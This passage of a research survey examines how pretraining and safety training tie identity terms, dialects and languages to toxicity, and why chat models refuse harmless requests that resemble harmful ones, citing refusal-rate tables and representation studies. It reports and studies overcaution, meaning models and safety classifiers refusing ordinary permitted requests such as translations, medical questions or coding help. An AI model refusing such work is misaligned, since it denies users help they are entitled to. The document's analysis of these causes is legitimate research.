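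Some developers now deliberately put safety behaviour into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and added the dialogues to the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models on text with regular reflections about safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks on a model trained this way succeeded 2.9% of the time, versus 9.9% for a comparable model trained without the reflections.

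These cases make it hard to separate two of the three possible sources of entanglement. A chatbot's refusals reflect its safety training data. If those refusals enter another model's pretraining text, that model learns the same link between certain requests and refusal before its own safety training begins. An overlap between harmfulness and refusal in a recent base model is therefore weak evidence that ordinary human writing caused the overlap. Researchers could get better evidence by studying models whose pretraining text they can search for chatbot transcripts, or by training two models on the same text, one with those transcripts and one without.

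## How do identity, dialect and language become tied to toxicity?

Words for minority groups become tied to toxicity mainly because abusers use them so often. Minority dialects become tied to it partly because the people who label training data misread them. Researchers first documented both links in toxicity classifiers, which learn from labelled comments. Similar problems then appeared in language models, because developers used these classifiers and labels to make the models less toxic. There is much less evidence that pretraining on ordinary text creates the links by itself.

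*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes. Sampling bias occurs because much abuse is aimed at minorities, so their names are overrepresented in toxic text, even if every label is correct. Annotation bias occurs when raters label harmless text as toxic, for example because they don't know the dialect. A base model can learn links caused by sampling bias from its pretraining text. It isn't trained on toxicity labels, so annotation bias has to come from elsewhere, such as the filter that selected the text, the safety-training data or the researcher's test.

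### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, noticed that their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They trained it on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, six times as often as chance predicts (a PMI of 1.8). The ratio was five for "queer", two for "muslim" and close to one for "black" and "white".

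In the training set used by Dixon and colleagues, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the share was similar in the training set, roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%), and a classifier that labeled every such comment toxic would be right more often than wrong. Dixon and colleagues point out that their network could have used the context, but that with too few harmless examples, training didn't push it to do so.

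They therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. For each term, this brought the proportion of toxic comments close to the average for comments of similar length. They compared comments of similar length because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they added the same number of random passages to another training set. They trained ten classifiers on each version of the training set and tested them on 77,000 sentences, which they made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___".

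Their main measure compares each term's false-positive rate with the overall rate and adds up the differences. It fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages but rose to 77.72 with the random ones. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The drop is direct evidence that the mix of training text caused part of the association, because the control rules out the amount of text as the explanation. But over 70% of the unevenness remained, and the experiment used a small classifier, not a language model.

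### African American English and its raters

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that the Perspective API service scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, at 95%.

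"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" examines two collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 and the other with about 100,000. It estimates the probability that each tweet is in African American English, using a word-based model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. Raters therefore associated the dialect more with rudeness than with hatred.

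Classifiers trained on these labels made different errors on African American English than on "white-aligned" English, the variety the dialect model associates with white users.

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Calls a tweet offensive when raters did not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection | Misses a tweet that raters called offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
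| Larger collection | Calls a tweet abusive when raters did not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection | Misses a tweet that raters called abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Even by the raters' own standards, the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English too often and tweets in the other dialect too rarely. When Sap and colleagues ran them on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, they were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. This comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

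An experiment with raters gives better evidence of annotation bias. Sap and colleagues showed the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of raters and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when raters saw only the text, 33.1% when they also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The difference must come from what the raters were told. However, three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't show which labels are right.

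The problem extends beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Besides annotation, possible causes include who uses a platform and how researchers choose what to label, both mentioned in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). For example, the smaller collection in Sap and colleagues' study began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Such a search also finds people using slurs their own community has reclaimed.

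Adding harmless examples helps correct sampling bias, but raters who misread a dialect will mislabel the new examples too. Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that relabelling the data was more effective than debiasing a model trained on it, likely because a debiasing method that treats the labels as correct still trains the model to reproduce their mistakes.

### When an association is information

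Text that contains certain words is more likely to be toxic, and a model that ignored this would make worse predictions. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, studied comments from the platform Civil Comments. Among comments that mentioned an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. With no other information, a classifier would be right to rate a comment that mentions an identity as about twice as likely to be toxic as one that doesn't.

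But 85% of the comments that mentioned an identity were not toxic, and a classifier can use the rest of the sentence to judge them. The association between identity and toxicity is an error if it still changes the score when the context already shows whether the comment is toxic. One test is to replace the word and ask whether a careful reader's judgement would change. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" doesn't make the sentence less toxic, so the score should stay the same. Replacing a slur with a neutral word can make a sentence less toxic, and in that case the score should change.

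An association can also be accurate in one kind of text and wrong in another. By the estimate above, most of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic. A check of 1,000 passages from the article text that Dixon and colleagues added found 99.5% to be harmless. A language model is trained on both kinds of text, so it needs to learn when the word signals toxicity rather than associate it with toxicity equally in both.

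Removing an association can also make the classifier worse at judging how common toxicity is. Reichert and colleagues rebalanced their training set to have 50,000 toxic and 50,000 non-toxic comments that mentioned an identity, and the same numbers that didn't. Before rebalancing, their simplest classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of the others. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged 10% and 6%. The ratio between the groups shrank, but the gap grew from two percentage points to four. Half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original comments, so the classifier flagged more comments in both groups. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem because they added relatively few passages, all of them harmless.

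### From classifiers to language models

Two 2021 studies tested the effects of using toxicity labels to detoxify language models. Both used models that are very small by current standards.

Xu and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, including fine-tuning on non-toxic comments and steering generation with a toxicity classifier. They then measured perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on harmless tweets. Classifier steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Loss therefore rose about twice as much on the tweets with identity words (1.46 against 0.74 per token).

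For dialect, Xu and colleagues had a better control, since each tweet in African American English had a counterpart with the same meaning in white-aligned English. Detoxification again raised perplexity more on the African American English tweets than on their counterparts. When people compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject if the tweet was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame sampling and annotation biases in the toxicity data. This is plausible, as all the methods relied on the same labels, but the researchers did not confirm it by repeating the detoxification with corrected labels.

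In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. As one would expect, it raised the loss more on the most toxic test documents (by 0.90) than on the least toxic ones (by 0.17). But it also raised the loss more on text about women and ethnic minorities than on comparable text about men and European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

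The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), and a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68). Yet filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. A filter with a biased classifier therefore makes some harmless subjects scarcer in the training data. The higher loss shows that the model predicts this text less well, but neither study measured whether the model's directions for toxicity and for a particular group overlap.

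The same bias then affected the evaluation. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and human raters disagreed with most of the high scores. When Welbl and colleagues gave the filtered model the start of a tweet to continue, Perspective API scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone relying on the automatic scores would have concluded that the model still linked the dialect with toxicity, but much of that link was in Perspective API.

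### Classifiers and chat models in 2026

Newer safety classifiers still make both kinds of error, although they have improved and, as language models themselves, should be better at using context. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, including three recent guard models, in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or insults. The table shows the results in four languages for Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model from 2025. Its ranking score is an AUROC. The last column gives individual native speakers' accuracy in labelling the same sentences, averaged over the two kinds, and is comparable with the ranking score.

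| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Hindi had the fewest false alarms in the table, but only because the model detected so little in that language. Across five systems and eleven languages, 51 of 55 combinations did reliably worse than native speakers. The larger guard models were much better than a small one in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi. Some associations are hard to give up because they also help detection. The simplest system, a list of offensive words, caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms.

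The study has two weaknesses. The guards are designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds the kind of safety system they favour in the paper.

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify because whether they are derogatory depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Several of the systems, including GPT-4o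 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more requests when the user said he was a Black man, but that refusals fell to near zero when the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race. They had asked the models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. If a model ties the dialect to toxicity, and toxicity to refusal, it should refuse speakers of the dialect more often, which is the opposite of this result.

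Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has tied caution to explicit identity words but not to dialect. If so, the correlation comes from safety training rather than pretraining, although the experiment doesn't separate the two. The dialect appeared in only one short, slangy instruction, so its casual tone could explain part of the effect. Dialect prompts drew fewer refusals but more negative answers, especially about politics and religion.

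Later stages of training can also add a bias against the dialect. Haq and Saldías cite work showing that reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, were about 4% less accurate on text in African American Language and often preferred white-aligned text. They also cite evidence that corpus filters disproportionately remove text in the dialect. A chat model could therefore treat the dialect differently for several reasons, even if the original web text didn't link the dialect to abuse.

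### Safety and language across layers

Unlike the studies above, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, by Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), measures whether directions inside a model overlap, specifically those for safety and language identity (which language a prompt is in). They translated thousands of risky questions about technology into seven languages and gave all eight versions of each to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Three other language models judged whether each answer was harmful.

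At every layer, they used sparse autoencoders to find the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the prompt's language. These "harm features" track whether the model gives a harmful answer, which is different from recognising a harmful request. For each harm feature, they took its highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features, then averaged the five results. Random directions in Llama would score about 0.02. They also counted how many features appeared in both sets.

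In Llama and Qwen, the overlap grew with depth. In the last third of the layers, where the features also predicted harmful answers best, it averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. Hindi in Qwen had the highest value, 0.57. In Gemma, the overlap was above that model's average in the early and middle layers but fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the last third. The two sets shared few features in any model, so the overlap came mostly from different features that point in similar directions.

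Switching off the harm features for Hindi reduced harmful answers in all three models, but because of the overlap it also made Llama and Qwen drift out of Hindi. Gemma, which had low overlap, stayed in the language. In another test, the researchers replaced Vietnamese harm features in Qwen with Chinese ones and switched off the Vietnamese features that predicted safe answers. Harmful answers fell by 4.0 percentage points, but the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. When they repeated the test with features nearly perpendicular to language identity, the model kept writing in Vietnamese, so the two concepts were partly separable, but harmful answers fell by only 2.4 points.

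English was the least entangled language by most of these measures. In Llama, the overlap between harm and language features was 0.18 for English, compared with 0.33 for Arabic, 0.41 for Chinese and 0.47 for Vietnamese. English harm features also had the least in common with those of other languages in the late layers of all three models.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar don't explain why. English dominates most pretraining text, so models may have had enough examples to separate harm from language in English. English may also dominate the safety training. The result may also come partly from the measuring tool. The researchers trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen on general text and chat logs that are probably mostly English. An autoencoder trained on little Vietnamese may have too few features to represent harm and language separately, even if the model does. Gemma's autoencoders came from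 a different project and had a different design, which may explain part of the contrast between Gemma and the other models.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar say they cannot tell whether the differences between models come from pretraining data, safety training or architecture, so the study doesn't show that pretraining data caused the overlap. The bilingual models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained would be better for investigating the cause, though they may be too small to have a clear concept of harm.

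## Why do models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

Models refuse harmless requests mainly because training them to refuse one request also makes them more likely to refuse others that they represent similarly. Pretraining strongly influences which requests a model represents similarly, and the safety-training data affects how far refusal spreads among them. The evidence for the effect of safety-training data is stronger than the evidence for pretraining, because researchers have changed the safety data and retrained models. Nobody seems to have changed how often harmful and harmless uses of the same words appear in pretraining text and then measured over-refusal.

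### Measuring over-refusal

The two usual tests are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, handwritten to resemble unsafe ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A language model wrote them from toxic starting words, and several other models checked them (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Discern Truth from Falsehood*). Most studies use a hard set of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that strong models still tend to refuse, so a high refusal rate on that set doesn't mean that a model refuses many everyday requests.

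Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier is unsuitable because a refusal is safe text. Many studies search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and others ask a language model to judge each response. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's judge instructions, which distinguish direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals.

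The method used to detect refusals can change the measured refusal rate considerably. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. A phrase search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses as refusals, but two judge models agreed on only 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model refuses in more conversational language.

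### Refusal rates in 2026

The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused in Jordan's test, according to both judges. HarmBench contains harmful requests, so a high refusal rate is good in the last column.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 91.6 |
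| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked prompts | 1.6 | 23.6 | 94.3 |

These models answer nearly all of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but they still refuse many other harmless requests. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, they refused 15–45%.

The last row matters because a separate classifier stops some requests before Opus 5 can answer them. On the hard set, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused about three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. A test that reports only the total can't be used to study the model's own representations.

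Separate classifiers probably explain much of the over-refusal in newer Claude models too. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused 41% of its items. Nearly all the refusals came with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the items about code but only 3% of the items about games. Anthropic says in the model's system card that its classifiers will block some harmless uses out of caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Opus 5.5 refused one harmless decision task 89% of the time when a gamble came first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first. The safety filter returned no reason, so the cause is unknown, but it can hardly be the task's content.

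Refusal rates also vary widely by subject, so no single number describes how much a model over-refuses. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam, while three other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of biology prompts designed to be legitimate research requests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*.

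The models in Jordan's table that refuse more harmless prompts also tend to refuse more harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models and attributes it to surface features that the harmful and harmless test items share. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. We would expect this if developers can easily make a model more or less cautious but find it harder to change which requests it is cautious about.

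### How one training step affects other prompts

All prompts pass through the same weights, so a training step on one prompt changes the answers to others. Lu and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on fine-tuning to calculate the size of this change. They apply it only to the first token of the answer, since that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a score. Let *J*(*x*) be the table that records how much each score for prompt *x* changes when each weight changes slightly. Let *G*(*x*, *y*) record how much the training loss changes with each score, when the desired answer is *y*. One step of size *η* changes the weights by −*η* *J*(*x*)ᵀ *G*(*x*, *y*), where ᵀ means that the rows and columns swap places. To find the effect on a second prompt *x*′, multiply this change by *J*(*x*′):

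change in the scores for *x*′ ≈ −*η* *J*(*x*′) *J*(*x*)ᵀ *G*(*x*, *y*) = −*η* *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*)

The product *K*(*x*′, *x*) = *J*(*x*′) *J*(*x*)ᵀ measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the weights. Another table, *A*(*x*′), converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which gives the full formula:

change in log-probabilities for *x*′ ≈ −*η* *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*)

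If *K* is zero, teaching the model to refuse *x* has no immediate effect on *x*′. If *K* is large, the refusal spreads.

Representations enter the formula through *K*. If training changes only a final layer that computes a refusal score from a prompt's representation, *K* is the dot product of the two prompts' representations. Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers, where the first is 1 if the prompt mentions killing and the second is 1 if the prompt is harmful. "Kill a person" is then (1, 1), "kill a Python process" is (1, 0), and a request for a bread recipe is (0, 0). Their dot products with "kill a person" are 2, 1 and 0. A training step that raises the refusal score for "kill a person" by 2 therefore also raises the score for "kill a Python process" by 1, and leaves the score for the bread recipe unchanged.

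The model in this example over-refuses even though it represents harm and killing at right angles, because the training example has both properties and the step increases the weight on both. An equal step in the opposite direction on the Python question would return its score to zero, but would also lower the score for killing a person from 2 to 1. Further training on both prompts can restore the difference, because the harmfulness coordinate separates them. If pretraining had merged the two properties into one dimension, as in the earlier weapons example, training this final layer could not fully separate them.

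In a complete network, *K* depends on every layer that training changes. If safety training starts from a base model, *K* at the first step depends entirely on the network's design and what it learned in pretraining.

### The measurements by Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with answers and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but all three refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. For part of the training, the smallest model had around a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes.

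The team then compared 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes from XSTest with 25 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Computing all of *K* would take too much memory, so they estimated the part for the most probable first tokens, using only some of the model's weights. They summarised this part as a single number, then divided it by the corresponding number for a prompt compared with itself. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes was high at the start of safety training and stayed fairly stable throughout. Lu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal comes from a similarity that base models learn in pretraining.

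The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts share words and sentence patterns by design, while Alpaca's instructions come from a different source. Part of the similarity could therefore reflect phrasing, as it did for the probes that seemed to detect harm. Even an untrained network might give a high similarity to two questions that begin "How do I kill", so computing *K* before pretraining would be a useful control. The summary number also ignores signs, so it measures how strongly one prompt affects another but not whether it increases refusal.

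One of Lu and colleagues' results suggests that the measure captures something besides harm. XSTest's harmless prompts were more similar to Alpaca's instructions than those instructions were to one another. The researchers suggest that an imperfection from pretraining caused this, but a difference in format or in how strongly the prompts depend on the weights might also explain it.

A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity matters. Before safety training, the researchers trained each model to move its representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes apart at a middle layer. They used 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones. XSTest was therefore no longer a fair test, so the table shows how often the models refused the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, which they had not seen.

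| Model | Standard safety training | Lookalikes added to the safety data | Representations separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

Compared with standard safety training, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by one or two points in the others. Some scores on general knowledge tests fell slightly. The middle and last columns use the same harmless lookalikes, so the gain must come from how the researchers used them. The experiment supports the claim that similar representations let refusal spread, but it does not show how much of that similarity came from pretraining text.

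### Harmless parts of harmful requests

A harmful request usually has many harmless parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training attaches refusal to these parts too. They call what remains after removing the harmful intent a refusal trigger.

To extract the triggers, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and then rewrite the request, keeping those events and changing only what was necessary. They submitted each rewritten request to GPT-4o and tried again if it refused. One original request was about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing sensitive documents from an office. Its trigger asks how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely.

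GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three ways. The first version kept all the content but used different words. The second could drop one element, in this case the word "legally". The third could drop any number, and became a question about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training. The training loss in this comparison weighted harmful examples at 0.2 and harmless ones at 0.8.

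| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Rewording a request without changing its content barely affected refusal rates, so the models had not simply memorised phrases. They refused less often when elements of the original request were missing. In Llama 3, the new training accounts for almost all of this pattern, because refusal rates were low and nearly equal beforehand. Llama 2, a chat model with earlier safety training, already refused the trigger more often than the loosest version, so the new training accounts for only about half of its 35-point fall.

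Llama 3 still refused the loosest version 45% of the time, up from 2% before training, so training had also made the model more likely to refuse in general. When the researchers gave harmful examples all the weight, Llama 3 refused every version 96–100% of the time, and the pattern nearly disappeared.

Xue and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2's representations, the ordinary user requests the model refused were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered. This agrees with the learning formula, although they measured cosine similarity between hidden states rather than *K*.

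### Matched and generic harmless examples

If harmless parts of harmful requests cause over-refusal, training the model on those parts paired with normal answers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues turned their triggers into 248 harmless training examples and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results for Llama 3 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and lower is better in every row. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, and the last gives the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

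| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary requests) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench (harmless half) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| SorryBench (harmful) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

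The matched examples worked much better with about a ninetieth of the data. However, refusal of harmless requests ended above its starting level in sixteen of the 20 comparisons that Xue and colleagues report, which come from five tests in each of four training set-ups. It was equal to the starting level in two and below it in two, although they write that their method brings refusal below that level. On OR-Bench's hard set, refusal stayed above 50% in every set-up.

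With the matched examples, the models also refused fewer harmful requests than with generic examples in all twelve comparisons. The largest drop was with reinforcement learning, where the share of SorryBench requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 8% to 25%. All these results come from a phrase search of the responses, so some responses counted as failures may not contain anything harmful.

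The model trained with generic examples refused a suspiciously high 96% of school mathematics problems, even though it had just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples and four times as many refusals as Xue and colleagues had matched examples, yet their models refused only 28–66% of OR-Bench's hard set. Xue and colleagues' training settings may have pushed the model unusually hard toward refusal, which would exaggerate the advantage of matched data.

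A smaller comparison avoids most of this problem. The researchers built other harmless training sets from the looser versions of the triggers. On Koala, refusal rose from 21% with the original triggers to 55% with the second version and 60% with the third, about as high as with Alpaca, while the share of SorryBench requests that got past the model fell from 8.0% to about 4%. So it matters how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones. The Python question example predicts both effects, because a harmless prompt with a large *K* corrects the spillover best but also lowers refusal of the harmful prompt it resembles.

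### The effect of single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words contribute to refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their design crosses prompts with words, so it can separate the effects of the two. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words of similar length, one associated with harm and one neutral, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the representation just before the model's answer. Subtracting the neutral version from the harm version cancels everything the two have in common, including the effect of having a stray word at the end. They then split each difference into four parts:

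shift(*p*, *w*) = *μ* + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*)

Here *μ* is the average shift over all prompts and words, *A* is the part specific to prompt *p*, *B* is the part specific to word *w*, and *I* is the remainder. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, *μ* accounted for 30% of the total squared length, *A* for 32%, *B* for 15% and *I* for 23%. Words as different as "bomb" and "illegal" therefore push the model partly in the same direction.

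This direction also generalized to prompts and words that the team hadn't used to compute it. On these, the harm word moved the representation the expected way in 95% of the combinations of a prompt and a word pair. Larger shifts went with larger increases in refusal, even after the researchers removed the average effect of each prompt and word (a rank correlation of 0.65). Adding half of the shared shift to 256 harmless prompts raised refusal by 6 percentage points, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

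However, adding a word can change what a prompt asks for. When the researchers added the ten words with the strongest effect, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. But nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A cautious person might also hesitate at a recipe request that ends with a slur.

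Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test. In harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused, replacing the word that contributed most to refusal with a synonym not associated with harm lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence changed refusal by at most 2 points.

Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. A language model that had not helped to write them classified only 61% of the new prompts as making the same request, compared with 86% in the control. On the new prompts that it classified this way, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. This smaller range is the better estimate of how much wording matters when the request stays the same. Changing one word can still affect whether a model answers, but models still refused most of the prompts they had refused before the change.

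Refusal also depends on context. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushed Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. In harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, "hack" scored higher than 99% of words, but in prompts that it nearly always answered, "hack" was in the middle of the ranking. Harmless and harmful XSTest prompts share "kill" as their most influential word, but the direction still ranked the harmful prompts higher almost perfectly (AUROC 0.94 to 0.998).

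That result seems to conflict with one from Lu and colleagues, who sorted XSTest prompts into two clusters by their representations and matched the true labels at most 76% of the time. But the two studies used different models, and clustering without labels splits prompts by whatever varies most in their representations. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested evidently contain the information needed to separate XSTest's prompts, so a model can over-refuse without completely merging the two concepts.

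The word scores may also reflect pretraining. A simple formula predicted a word's score in ordinary prompts from its token embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Safety data is unlikely to contain most of the 71,583 words in harmful requests. The model must therefore extend refusal from the words it saw to similar ones, and it presumably learned most of those similarities in pretraining. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test base models, and they say their study does not show that safety training created the direction. Scoring the words at several points during safety training would help settle whether it did.

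### The same text in different tasks

Over-refusal depends on what the user wants done with a text as well as on the text's words and subject. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) placed harmless, sensitive and harmful texts inside tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They count a refusal to translate an alarming sentence as over-refusal, because translating it is a legitimate task. In a version with twelve tasks, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 37% of translations and 28% of sentiment analyses, but less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

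In the middle layers, prompts formed clusters by task, and the wrongly refused ones lay inside these clusters, among prompts that the model had answered. The researchers had expected them to lie near harmful prompts if a single refusal direction explained both wrong and correct refusals. The direction from answered to wrongly refused prompts also differed between tasks, and its cosine with the direction for correct refusals was only 0.41 at layer 17.

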